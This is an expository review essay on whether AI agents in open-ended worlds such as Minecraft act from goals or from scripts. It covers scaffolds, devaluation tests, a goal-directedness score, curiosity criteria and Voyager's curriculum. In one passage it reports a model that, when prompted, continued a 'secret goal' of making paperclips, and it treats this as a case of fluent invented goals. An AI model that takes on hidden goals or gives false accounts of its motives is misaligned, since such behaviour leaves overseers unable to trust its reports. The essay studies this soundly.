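# Goal-directed and scripted behaviour in AI agents in open-ended environments

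## Agents, open worlds and where a goal can come from

An AI agent is a model and the software that lets it observe, act and remember over many steps. In recent work the model is usually a large language model, a neural network that continues text. Researchers place these agents in virtual worlds, often versions of the building game Minecraft, where they explore, gather materials, build structures and write about what they mean to do next. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding assistants on a simulated island for thirty hours, and one assistant spelled out its name in cubes.

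The dispute is over whether such behaviour is goal-directed or scripted. Behaviour is goal-directed when an agent selects it for its predicted outcome and adjusts it when that outcome, or the route to it, changes. Behaviour is scripted when code, a prompt or a pattern from the model's training fixes it in advance. Either kind could produce a tower in a block world, or the sentence "I wanted to build a tower". Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the agent works and where a goal could have come from.

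### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness in some sources), turns it into an agent by running a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message.

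In a virtual world, the tools are bodily actions. In an invented example, a plain has forty loose blocks and a high wall with a lake behind it. The scaffold fetches an observation, which is a text list of every object in view with its name and position, and passes it to the model. The model returns a request to pick up block 7. The simulator lifts the block and sends back a new list, which the scaffold appends to the model's context before calling the model again. On a replay, a few hundred of these rounds look like an afternoon of continuous activity.

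Only the text of the conversation carries information from one call to the next. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call, and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change. Each model has a context window, which limits how much it can process in one call. When the conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Many agents therefore also have persistent memory, which consists of files or stored programs that survive when the scaffold clears the working context. An intention that lasts from one session to the next must either be stored in this memory or arise again from the same prompt and weights.

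The prompt always contains text before the user's first word. Codex, for example, inserts standing instructions, tool definitions, a note on permissions and a description of the local folder. This standing text is called the system prompt. It may state a goal and may include a persona, the part of the prompt or files that describes what sort of character the agent is.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) puts the division of labour into a formula. A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action in each situation, and the policy of the whole agent depends on two others:

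$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = f(\pi_{\text{model}},\ \pi_{\text{scaffold}})$$

Each $\pi$ is a policy, which gives the probability of every possible action in the current situation. The situation consists of the task prompt and all earlier actions, tool outputs and observations. The function $f$ has no general form, so an observer can't work out the model's contribution from a replay, which shows only the left-hand side of the equation. To isolate that contribution, an experimenter has to hold the scaffold fixed and vary the model, or the reverse.

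By contrast, in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) kept the model and code the same and changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small controller program then automatically resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, mean scores rose by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The agent also used more computation, and Rodionov does not claim to have separated the effect of using information better from that of the extra computation. Still, an observer comparing the two agents could easily have attributed the higher scores to greater determination, even though the difference began with one instruction.

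The designer of a reinforcement learning agent writes a reward function, which returns a number after each action, and training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward it can expect. The reward function specifies the goal in code, though the trained agent may pursue something other than what the designer meant. During a run, a language-model agent usually receives no reward and its weights do not change, but developers used reward in earlier training to reinforce the kinds of response they preferred.

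### What makes a world open-ended

An open-ended environment allows many courses of action and sets no single task that ends the run. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) defines it as having no time horizon, final objective or fixed end state. Open-world games are the usual test-beds. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) characterises them by large state spaces and sparse feedback, so an agent can act for a long time without any signal that it is doing well. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "open-endedness" to describe the learning itself. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) applies the term to learning that goes on continually with ever greater complexity, and lists environments for it such as Crafter and the NetHack Learning Environment. An environment can be open-ended in the first sense even if the agent in it does not learn.

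No system is completely open-ended. Nachkov and colleagues point out that even an instruction as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" constrains the goals an agent will come up with.

Most evaluations score agents on fixed tasks, which reveals little about where an agent's goals come from because the tester chose the goal. The scores are also ambiguous, since a high one may reflect a solution the model already knew from its training text and a low one may reflect clumsy controls. Removing the task makes it possible to study where the agent's goals come from, but it also removes the standard for scoring its behaviour.

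### Where a goal can come from

A goal can come from the system prompt as well as from the designer's reward, even when the agent is told it has no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told his agents "You have no external task and can do what you want", but in the same prompt he described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. Exploring was therefore at least consistent with their instructions. Nachkov and colleagues use the term "programmed curiosity" for the same mechanism in their own system, where the agent listed and read the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged exploration.

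A persona works less directly, since it describes a character and leaves the model to infer what that character would do. The island agents had a file that described them as "naturally curious". An ablation, which removes one component of a system to see how the behaviour changes, can test whether a line like that matters in a given case.

The scaffold's automatic messages are easy to overlook because replays tend to omit them. Language models often end their turn and wait, so scaffolds for long runs send automatic replies in the user's place. On the island, the reply was, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This message doesn't specify an activity, but it rules out inactivity, so the agent will end up doing something. Nachkov and colleagues' scaffold went further and inserted a short reminder to generate a task just before the agent was due to do so.

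An agent's goals can also come from patterns in its training data. With no user request, Nachkov and colleagues' agent set itself to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, all of which are common exercises in beginners' programming tutorials. The model was small (Qwen3-4B, about four billion parameters) and the observations were informal, but Szeider's runs with much larger models support the same conclusion. GPT-5 produced projects in all three of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature in all three of its runs. Because both models received the same prompt, the difference most likely lies in the models, and Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and architecture.

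The names used in the world also suggest goals. An object called "block" and an action called "place" suggest building, and the tallest rock on the island appeared in the observations as "Spire", which suggests climbing.

The last source of goals is the agent's own notes. A plan the agent wrote in one session re-enters the prompt in the next, where it works much like an instruction from a person. Missing notes can also affect what an agent does. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, and in the next run it generated the same task again. An observer who couldn't see the memory file might have mistaken this repetition for commitment to a project.

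### Three senses of "scripted"

Critics who call an agent's behaviour scripted can mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Coded behaviour comes from the scaffold's program, without any choice by the model. In some of Rodionov's runs, the controller restarted the game whenever it ended, and the model had instructions never to restart. These restarts recovered roughly 34 to 60 per cent of the gap between his general agent and one with a scaffold built for those games. The log of such a run shows a sensible pattern of retrying in which the model had no part, so the way to detect coded behaviour is to read the code.

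Prompted behaviour comes from text given to the model. The restart rule was prompted before it was coded. The game description already included the rule, and the model could follow it or fail to. To test whether a behaviour is prompted, researchers can change the text and run the agent again.

Recalled behaviour, like the leap-year checker, comes from a pattern that the model picked up in training. It is the hardest kind to rule out, because experimenters can't delete a pattern from the weights as they can delete a line from a prompt. Instead, they change the world the agent acts in. *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of exploration in Minecraft, first filtered out tasks that depend on prior knowledge of the game, which is widely written about online.

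The three can combine in one action. The request for "something creative" may come from a prompt, the idea of a tower from a recalled pattern, and the placement of the blocks from a coded routine.

### The tower

In the earlier example of the plain with the wall, the agent has stacked nine blocks beside the wall and climbed them, and the lake has appeared in its observations. It outputs, "I wanted to see what was behind the wall." The table lists possible explanations for the tower.

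| Explanation | What would tell against it |
|---|---|
| The scaffold contains a building routine and runs it when the agent is idle | The code has no such routine, or the same model builds under a different scaffold |
| The system prompt asks for something creative | Towers are just as common after the experimenter deletes the request |
| The persona describes a keen builder | An agent with the persona of a timid gardener builds as many |
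| Automatic "keep going" messages push the agent to fill the time | The agent starts and finishes the tower before the first message arrives |
| The names "block" and "stack" suggest it | Stacking continues when the world lists only "object 7" and "action C" |
| A note from an earlier session proposes a tower | A copy of the agent without the note builds one too |
| Training rewarded finished products that a user can admire | A version of the model from before that training builds as often |
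| In the training text, blocks go with towers, and the model repeats the pattern | In a world where straight stacks slide apart, the agent finds by trial an unfamiliar structure that holds |
| The agent drops blocks where it stands, and the pile is an accident | It replaces a block that the experimenter has knocked off |
| The agent stacks blocks in order to see over the wall | It goes on stacking once the lake is in view, or ignores a ladder that stands nearby |

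Several of these explanations can be true at once, which complicates the tests. If the prompt and the object names would each be enough to produce a tower, removing only one changes nothing, and a careless experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Such causes have to be removed together. The test for reward in training is also hard to run, because only the developer has the earlier version of most commercial models.

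The agent's sentence about the wall is among the weakest evidence, though it looks the most direct. The process that generates all the agent's output can easily produce a plausible reason for building a tower, whether or not that reason played any part in the building. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4 continue a private thought that began "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of the model's training encouraged this goal, and conclude that the model was drawing on the AI characters in its training text. Because the opening words presupposed a secret goal, the case doesn't measure how often models invent one unprompted, but it does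 show how fluent and specific an invented goal can be.

Another weakness of explanations after the fact is that they can fit an outcome whether or not the agent predicted it. One of Szeider's agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes first. It then reported "a strong internal pull" to consult its core identity and said the outcome was consistent with its nature.

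An agent's statements about its goals still have some value. In Marks and colleagues' view, a model simulates a character, and it is sensible to speak of that character's goals because they help predict what the assistant will do. A statement can also cause later behaviour, because once the agent has output "I will build a tower", the scaffold includes those words in the prompt for every later call. A goal that the agent states beforehand, and that correctly predicts what it does when the usual route is closed, is therefore much better evidence than a reason it gives after the tower is built.

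Suppose, finally, that the system prompt had told the agent to find out what was behind the wall. The goal would then come entirely from someone else, but the agent might still take the ladder when there was one, build when there was none, and stop as soon as the lake came into view. By the definition at the start, that is goal-directed behaviour. Whether an agent pursues a goal flexibly is therefore a separate question from who supplied it, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. Nachkov and colleagues' agent solved the tasks it set itself very well, but its choice of tasks was repetitive and followed its training data. The two questions also need different tests. An experimenter can trace the origin of a goal by removing the candidate sources before the run starts, and can test the pursuit by leaving the prompt alone and moving the ladder halfway through.

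## What makes behaviour goal-directed and exploration curious

Moving the ladder halfway through a run shows whether an agent adapts. But having a goal must involve more than adapting, because water running downhill also flows around a log, and hardly anyone thinks water has a goal. Philosophers, animal psychologists and computer scientists have each tried to define goal-directed behaviour more exactly.

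### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. He called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle work out its next move from the electronics or the source code, but it is far quicker to suppose that the program wants to win and knows the rules. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) similarly describes Dennett's view as treating talk of goals as one level of explanation, which people turn to when a system is too complex to explain through its physics or design.

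The definition suits language-model agents because nobody can predict a model's next action by reading its weights, and it doesn't require anything inside the model that resembles a human wish. Its weakness is that rival descriptions often predict the same behaviour. "The agent stacks blocks in order to see over walls" and "the agent stacks blocks whenever it stands next to a wall" predict the same actions until the agent meets a wall it can already see over. Research on people faces the same problem. As *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes, the same action can come from goal-directed control, habit or both, so behaviour alone rarely reveals its source. To tell two descriptions apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which they predict different actions.

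### The devalued food

Animal psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing it no longer brings food. If the rat now presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings food and that the food is bad, so the pressing was goal-directed. If it keeps pressing as before, the pressing was a habit triggered by the sight of the lever. *Predictive representations* (2024) cites experiments that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981 among the early uses of this test.

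The food tray must be empty because, if food still arrived, the rat would taste it and press less and less through trial and error, even if its pressing had been pure habit.

*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained animals often keep responding for food they no longer want, but remain sensitive to the food's loss of value when experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that partly governs habits. An action can therefore start out goal-directed and become a habit with practice, without looking any different. Such habits are harder to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create them in healthy volunteers through very long training.

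Passing the test also does not prove that an agent works through the consequences of its actions step by step. An agent could instead store, for each situation, a summary of which situations usually follow, called a successor representation, and multiply that by what each one is currently worth. Such an agent would also stop pressing the lever when the food lost its value. *Predictive representations* points out that the early experiments changed only the reward, so they cannot rule this mechanism out. To detect it, an experimenter has to change the route as well, for example by letting the agent discover, away from the levers, that the passage behind one of them now leads somewhere else, which would make the stored summary out of date. This is a good reason for the definition of goal-directed behaviour to mention both the outcome and the route.

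### Devaluation in artificial agents

The test is easy to adapt to an agent in a virtual world. Suppose an agent learns that a red lever delivers berries and a blue lever delivers planks, and that both are useful. In a separate session without the levers, it eats some berries and loses health. The experimenter then returns it to the levers, which now deliver nothing. A goal-directed agent should pull the red lever less and the blue lever about as often as before. The blue lever is a control, because an agent that pulled both levers less might just have become less active.

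Schulz and Scheuber propose a fuller design of this kind to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour in people. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless. They would then test both copies without feedback. If compulsion comes from weak goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding, with little knowledge of which response earns which outcome. If it comes from an excess of habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding, with its knowledge of outcomes intact. Because simple tasks have many solutions, they rely most on a further test, in which they would silence the internal pathway from cue to response and see whether sensitivity to the outcome returns. This test requires a network in which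 the experimenter can find such a pathway.

The lever test is harder to interpret for language models than for rats, because a model has read many stories about poisoned berries and may stop pulling the lever because characters in such stories stop eating them. In the terms used earlier, the sensible response would then be a recalled pattern. Schulz and Scheuber suggest measuring the extent of this problem by asking models from other developers to forecast the result from the written materials alone. They tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4 scored as anxious after reading accounts of traumatic events, and three outside models predicted both the direction and the size of the change. When outside models can forecast a result from the text, we can't tell from that result whether the tested model used an inner process or just continued the text. For the lever test, this is a reason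 to use outcomes with no familiar associations and to let the agent discover the loss of value for itself.

The closest experiment so far changed the goal instead of the value of the outcome. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a text-based household game and varied only the instruction, keeping the state of the house, the history of play and the list of available actions the same. The paper illustrates the idea with a checkout page, where an agent told to buy now should place the order and an agent told to revise its selection should go back to the cart. The test consisted of 812 pairs of goals that called for different actions in the same situation, built from 134 games the model had not seen in training. A model passed a pair only if it ranked a correct action first under both goals, which random choice would achieve 0.3 per cent of the time.

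A small model (Qwen2.5-3B), trained to imitate successful play, passed 19.5 per cent of the pairs. In more than half of its errors it chose the action that was right for the other goal, so it was following the situation and ignoring the instruction. Yet it completed 60.4 per cent of the unseen games. The pairs are harder than ordinary play, since Guo and colleagues selected them for conflict, but the gap shows that a model can complete many games while often acting out of habit. Further training, in which the model ranked the same actions under several goals, cut these habitual errors to 6.4 per cent of decisions and raised success in unseen games to 91.8 per cent. How much a model acts out of habit evidently depends on its training.

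This test is still not devaluation, because an agent can pass by reading its current instruction correctly, whereas the rat has to combine two facts learned on different occasions. But it does test prompted goals in the form that most language-model agents receive.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a goal-commitment task that measures how readily people and models give up a goal when a better one is available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. Human participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 all switched often enough for the researchers to estimate how much better an alternative had to be before they switched. An agent that sticks to a goal after it has stopped being the best choice is behaving rather like the overtrained rat, though an observer might admire its persistence as dedication.

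### A score for goal-directedness

Devaluation tests one action and one outcome at a time. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) used Dennett's idea to define a measure for whole policies, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). By their definition, an agent is goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to get that thing.

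The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it serves the supposed goal. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. The resulting set, $\Pi_U$, includes perfect pursuers of the goal, clumsy ones and agents that avoid it, so the measure doesn't assume that only competent agents have goals. The randomness keeps out habits that have nothing to do with the goal. The score is the success of the best predictor in this set, minus the success of a blind guess:

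$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $\pi'$ is a policy from the set, $D$ ranges over the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the agent has when it makes decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the agent actually does.

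A small example makes the formula concrete. One of two boxes holds a reward. A fair coin decides which, and a lamp above the box shows the agent where the reward is. The policies in $\Pi_U$ then differ only in one number $q$, the probability of choosing the box with the reward. If the agent chooses rightly a share $p$ of the time, its score is

$$\max_q\ \big[\,p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)+\ln 2\,\big]$$

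and the maximum lies at $q=p$. An agent that always chooses rightly has $p=1$ and scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). For nine right choices in ten, the sum is $0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1+\ln 2$, which is about 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues' own example is a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, and it scores 0.19.

An agent that always goes left finds the reward half the time. The best predictor is then $q=0.5$, which is no better than a blind guess, so the score is 0. This is correct because the agent ignores the lamp. But if the reward is always in the left box, the same policy is right every time and scores the full 0.69, as much as the agent that follows the lamp, even though only the environment has changed. The table shows the results for five policies.

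| Policy | Reward left or right at random | Reward on the left nine times in ten | Reward always on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the lit box | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Choose the lit box nine times in ten | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Always choose the unlit box | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, where the reward is usually on the left, an agent with a fixed habit gets the same score as one that really pursues the reward but makes mistakes. This may be the most worrying case for anyone who studies agents in the field. The score can distinguish the two only if the environment varies in the right respect, and a record of one successful run in one world may contain no such variation.

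The score in the row for the unlit box is intentional, because an agent that always avoids the reward is as unlikely to do so by accident as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can instead give such agents a negative score.

The score can be read as an amount of evidence. A score of 0.69 for a choice means that the choice is twice as probable if the agent is pursuing the reward as if it is tossing a coin. Over ten such choices the scores add up to 6.9, and the whole sequence is about a thousand times as probable. Long tasks therefore allow higher scores than short ones, so totals from different worlds aren't directly comparable. Easy goals give little evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in a small grid world from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the score of an optimal agent fell because more policies did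 well. For the same reason, the goal of making a pile will score low in a world full of loose blocks.

When the goal is unknown, the method scores the agent against a class of utility functions and keeps the highest score. If the class is rich enough, any agent that behaves predictably counts as perfectly directed at performing the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which features of the world may count as targets and excluding the agent's own actions. They add that scoring a language model against its own text would not be very insightful.

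The score has two practical limits in open worlds. An experimenter has to run other policies in the same environment to compute it, so a replay alone isn't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible in an environment as large as Minecraft. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of forty squares.

### The "eye of the beholder" objections

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such score measures an objective property of the agent. Some of their objections concern special cases, such as a grid without cheese, where every route is equally good and nobody can tell a random walk from a search. All behaviours then tie for the highest possible score, but that score is zero, which seems reasonable when there is no evidence. Their example of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns is harder to dismiss, because whether the mouse's choices count as affecting the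 outcome depends on how the modeller describes the situation.

A deeper problem is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not go if it could only eat the cheese later. Every goal has slightly more and slightly less specific versions, and the same behaviour fits many of them. The standard model also handles multiple agents poorly. If two mice compete for the cheese and each has to guess what the other will do, the causal diagram contains loops. Methods for handling these loops exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

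Mechanistic accounts, which look for the goal inside the model, have problems too. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that recognises it in one place may miss it in another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is heading for cheese without representing cheese. To support their criticism, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against probing, because most probes read a single model's activations while it works on a problem, rather than the raw weights of hundreds of separately trained networks.

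If, as Dennett holds, having a goal just means that a goal-based description predicts a system's behaviour well, then several descriptions can be equally valid, and what we measure is how well a modelling framework fits the system. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that researchers should watch how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what any agent's goal is.

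We can accept most of this and still use the measurements. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals. A quantity can also depend on a framework without being a matter of opinion. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who computes the score of "always go left" in the two-box world with a random reward will get zero.

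The problem of granularity also seems easier to resolve when the experimenter can intervene. An experimenter can swap the cheese to find out whether the mouse wants that particular cheese or any cheese. If two goals predict different behaviour in some situation, testing the agent there can distinguish them, and if they never do, it matters little which one we name. No one can run all these tests, so a claim about an agent's goal will always be relative to the alternatives that someone has ruled out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly rearranges grids while keeping their difficulty the same, and probes the activations for goal-relevant information. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a related problem by comparing what an agent does with what it has shown it can do.

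Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Their critique rules out saying that an agent "has the goal" of building a tower without mentioning the alternatives or the range of worlds in which researchers tested the claim.

### Curiosity as a reward

An agent may explore only to find something out. In 1960, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne described curiosity as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. Computer scientists turned this into intrinsic motivation, a reward that comes from learning or novelty rather than from an assigned task. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces how the idea changed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, developed much of the idea.

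In the early version of curiosity-driven exploration, the agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. Familiar places stop giving reward once the agent can predict them perfectly, so it moves on to places it predicts poorly. This scheme fails when the agent finds a television showing random static. The agent can never learn to predict the static, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching for the reward. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

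The remedy was to reward learning progress, which is the fall in the error and not the error itself. If $e_t$ is the prediction error on visit $t$, the two rewards are

$$r_t^{\text{error}}=e_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t^{\text{progress}}=e_{t-1}-e_t$$

An invented building with three rooms shows the difference over four visits to each.

| Room | Average error on visits 1 to 4 | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
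|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television showing static | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lock with a rule the agent can learn | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the television to the lock, and the gap between them grows with every visit. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it gains only from visiting the lock, and only until it has learned the rule. But progress is harder to estimate than error, because each guess about the static is either right or wrong, and a run of lucky guesses looks just like learning. Amayuelas and colleagues mention WorldLLM, a system in which rewarding prediction error worked best and rewarding learning progress did worse because of such estimation problems.

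Schmidhuber later described the same idea in terms of compression. An agent that discovers a regularity in its history can store that history in less space, and its reward is the rate at which the stored history shrinks. In an extension called PowerPlay, the agent also invents the problems it works on.

### Five commitments

Amayuelas and colleagues object that researchers on language-model agents have borrowed the word "curiosity" without the mechanisms that gave it meaning. They list five commitments that a system should meet to be called curious and propose behavioural tests for four of them. The tests are meant for systems whose inner workings an observer can't inspect.

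| Commitment | Behavioural test |
|---|---|
| C1. The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions | Before acting, it states what will happen, and the experimenter scores the statement against the result |
| C2. Those predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes | Errors on new cases fall after a controlled set of observations, and fall by more than in a copy that didn't receive them |
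| C3. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them | Between actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and the preference vanishes when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal |
| C4. The improvement outlasts the context window | Accuracy survives a reset that keeps the agent's persistent memory, but not one that also wipes it |
| C5. In open-ended settings, it decides for itself what to investigate | None |

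An agent that meets the first four criteria is curious about a subject someone else has set. The fifth criterion applies only to open-ended curiosity. It has no behavioural test of its own, but the ablations that trace where a goal came from would also test for it.

Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating a new material. If it produces varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context, they call it a stochastic explorer. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each one predicts for each possible experiment, run the experiment for which the predictions differ most, and then revise the hypotheses. Both agents try many things and may keep notes, so their activity logs could look much the same.

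The commitments exclude a good deal of current work. Some training methods give a model a "curiosity" bonus when its own output is unusual, which fails C1 because the prediction doesn't involve the environment. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that keeps a growing library of programs, retains what it learns but has no component that scores its predictions, so expected learning can't guide its choices as C3 requires. Automated research systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve choose their own subgoals, but they don't meet C5 because people supply the overall frame. WorldLLM, by contrast, is an example of the first four commitments. It keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment behaves, revises them based on what happens, and uses intrinsic rewards to pick actions, without changing the model's weights.

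### Do present agents explore only at random?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore stochastically. Since the weights don't change during a run, the model remains a fixed function from context to a probability distribution over the next piece of text. Increasing the randomness, generating many candidates or retrieving documents changes only the function's input or how its output is sampled.

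Models can learn within their context even if the function they compute is fixed. After a model has read ten results from an unfamiliar machine, its prediction of the eleventh is often better than its first guess. Laplace's rule of succession shows how a fixed function can do this. It estimates the chance of heads from $h$ heads in $n$ tosses as $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which gives 1/2 before any tosses and 9/12 = 0.75 after eight heads in ten. The rule's predictions for a biased coin tend to improve as the record of tosses grows, because that record is part of its input. A language model's context can serve as the same kind of record.

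Amayuelas and colleagues concede much of this. They cite work that treats in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, and they allow that it can satisfy C1 and C2 "with some limitations". That concession is in tension with their slogan. If an agent's predictions improve because of what it has just observed, the distribution it acts on changes with the evidence, so "sampling from a fixed distribution" describes the weights better than it describes the agent.

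Amayuelas and colleagues maintain their position on C3 and C4. A bare model fails C4 because lessons held only in its context are lost when the context is cleared. But an agent that writes "the third lever opens the gate" in its persistent memory, and reads the note after a reset, could pass the C4 test as worded. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a memory-based system could satisfy the commitments, but they expect that lasting learning at scale may require changes to the weights.

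That leaves C3, where the dispute is about evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues say that task reward, retrieved examples and the accumulated context drive the actions of present agents, and that no amount of prompting will make them explore curiously. They may be right about the typical agent, whose designers never built in a preference for informative actions. But a language model might have acquired such a preference from training on many accounts of people investigating things. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside the network, their own rule is to say that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". By that standard, the claim should be roughly that nobody has shown that current agents explore curiously, since saying that they do not is too strong. One study they cite did train a policy to seek learning progress in a frozen model that learns from its context, but it worked only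 when the agent's actions did not change the environment.

Their C3 test must be adjusted for an ordinary agent, which has no separate intrinsic signal to remove. An experimenter could instead offer three doors that are equally useful for the task. The agent has already seen what is behind the first. The second shows something different and random each time, like the television, and the third hides a mechanism whose rule the agent could learn. An agent that picks at random will spread its choices evenly, and one that only seeks surprise will keep returning to the second door. An agent that chooses in order to learn should prefer the mechanism and lose interest once it can predict it. The system prompt must not encourage exploration, because the agent might then choose the mechanism only to follow instructions.

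Devaluation provides a further check, because information can lose its value, as food can. In a separate session, the experimenter gives the agent a full and accurate description of the mechanism to read, then returns the agent to the doors. If the agent had been opening that door to find out how the mechanism works, it should now stop opening it.

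## Agents instructed to explore: Voyager, Generative Agents and Project Sid

The experiment with the three doors needs a system prompt that does not encourage exploration. The best-known agents in open worlds had prompts that encouraged it, or that gave them a character or a community to serve. Voyager (2023), Generative Agents (2023) and Project Sid (2024) ran on models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. But their designers published much of the text they gave the agents, so we can list what each agent received and see what that text added.

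### Voyager's curriculum

Minecraft players gather raw materials and craft them into tools, which let them reach rarer materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that plays the game by writing short programs. The agent receives a text description of its surroundings instead of a picture. Its scaffold calls GPT-4 separately to choose the next task, to write a program for it, and to judge whether the program worked.

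Voyager's automatic curriculum chooses the agent's tasks. Its prompt begins with a goal, written in the voice of a player: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". The prompt then lists the agent's possessions and surroundings, the tasks it has completed or failed, and rules for the next task. The task must be novel and interesting but not too hard. It should lead to rare resources and better tools, and it must fit a template such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". In the sample answer, a player with an empty inventory is told to get a wood log.

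The rules also bar the curriculum from proposing building, placing, planting or trading, because Voyager cannot see and its checker would need a picture to confirm the result. Shelters are excluded too, even at night. The stated reason is that the player wants to explore and not stay in one place. Voyager might seem restless and uninterested in building in a replay because of these instructions in the prompt. It also travelled 2.3 times as far as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. The prompt for writing programs includes an instruction to search in a random direction every time, which may explain part of that distance.

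The scaffold is also at least partly responsible when Voyager starts with simple tasks, gives up on one it keeps failing or carries on after dying. Until the agent has completed seven tasks, the scaffold shows the curriculum only the basic items in the agent's inventory, such as wood, coal and pickaxes. It withholds the agent's health and the time of day until the agent has completed fifteen. It drops a task after four failed attempts. When the character dies, it reappears nearby with all its possessions.

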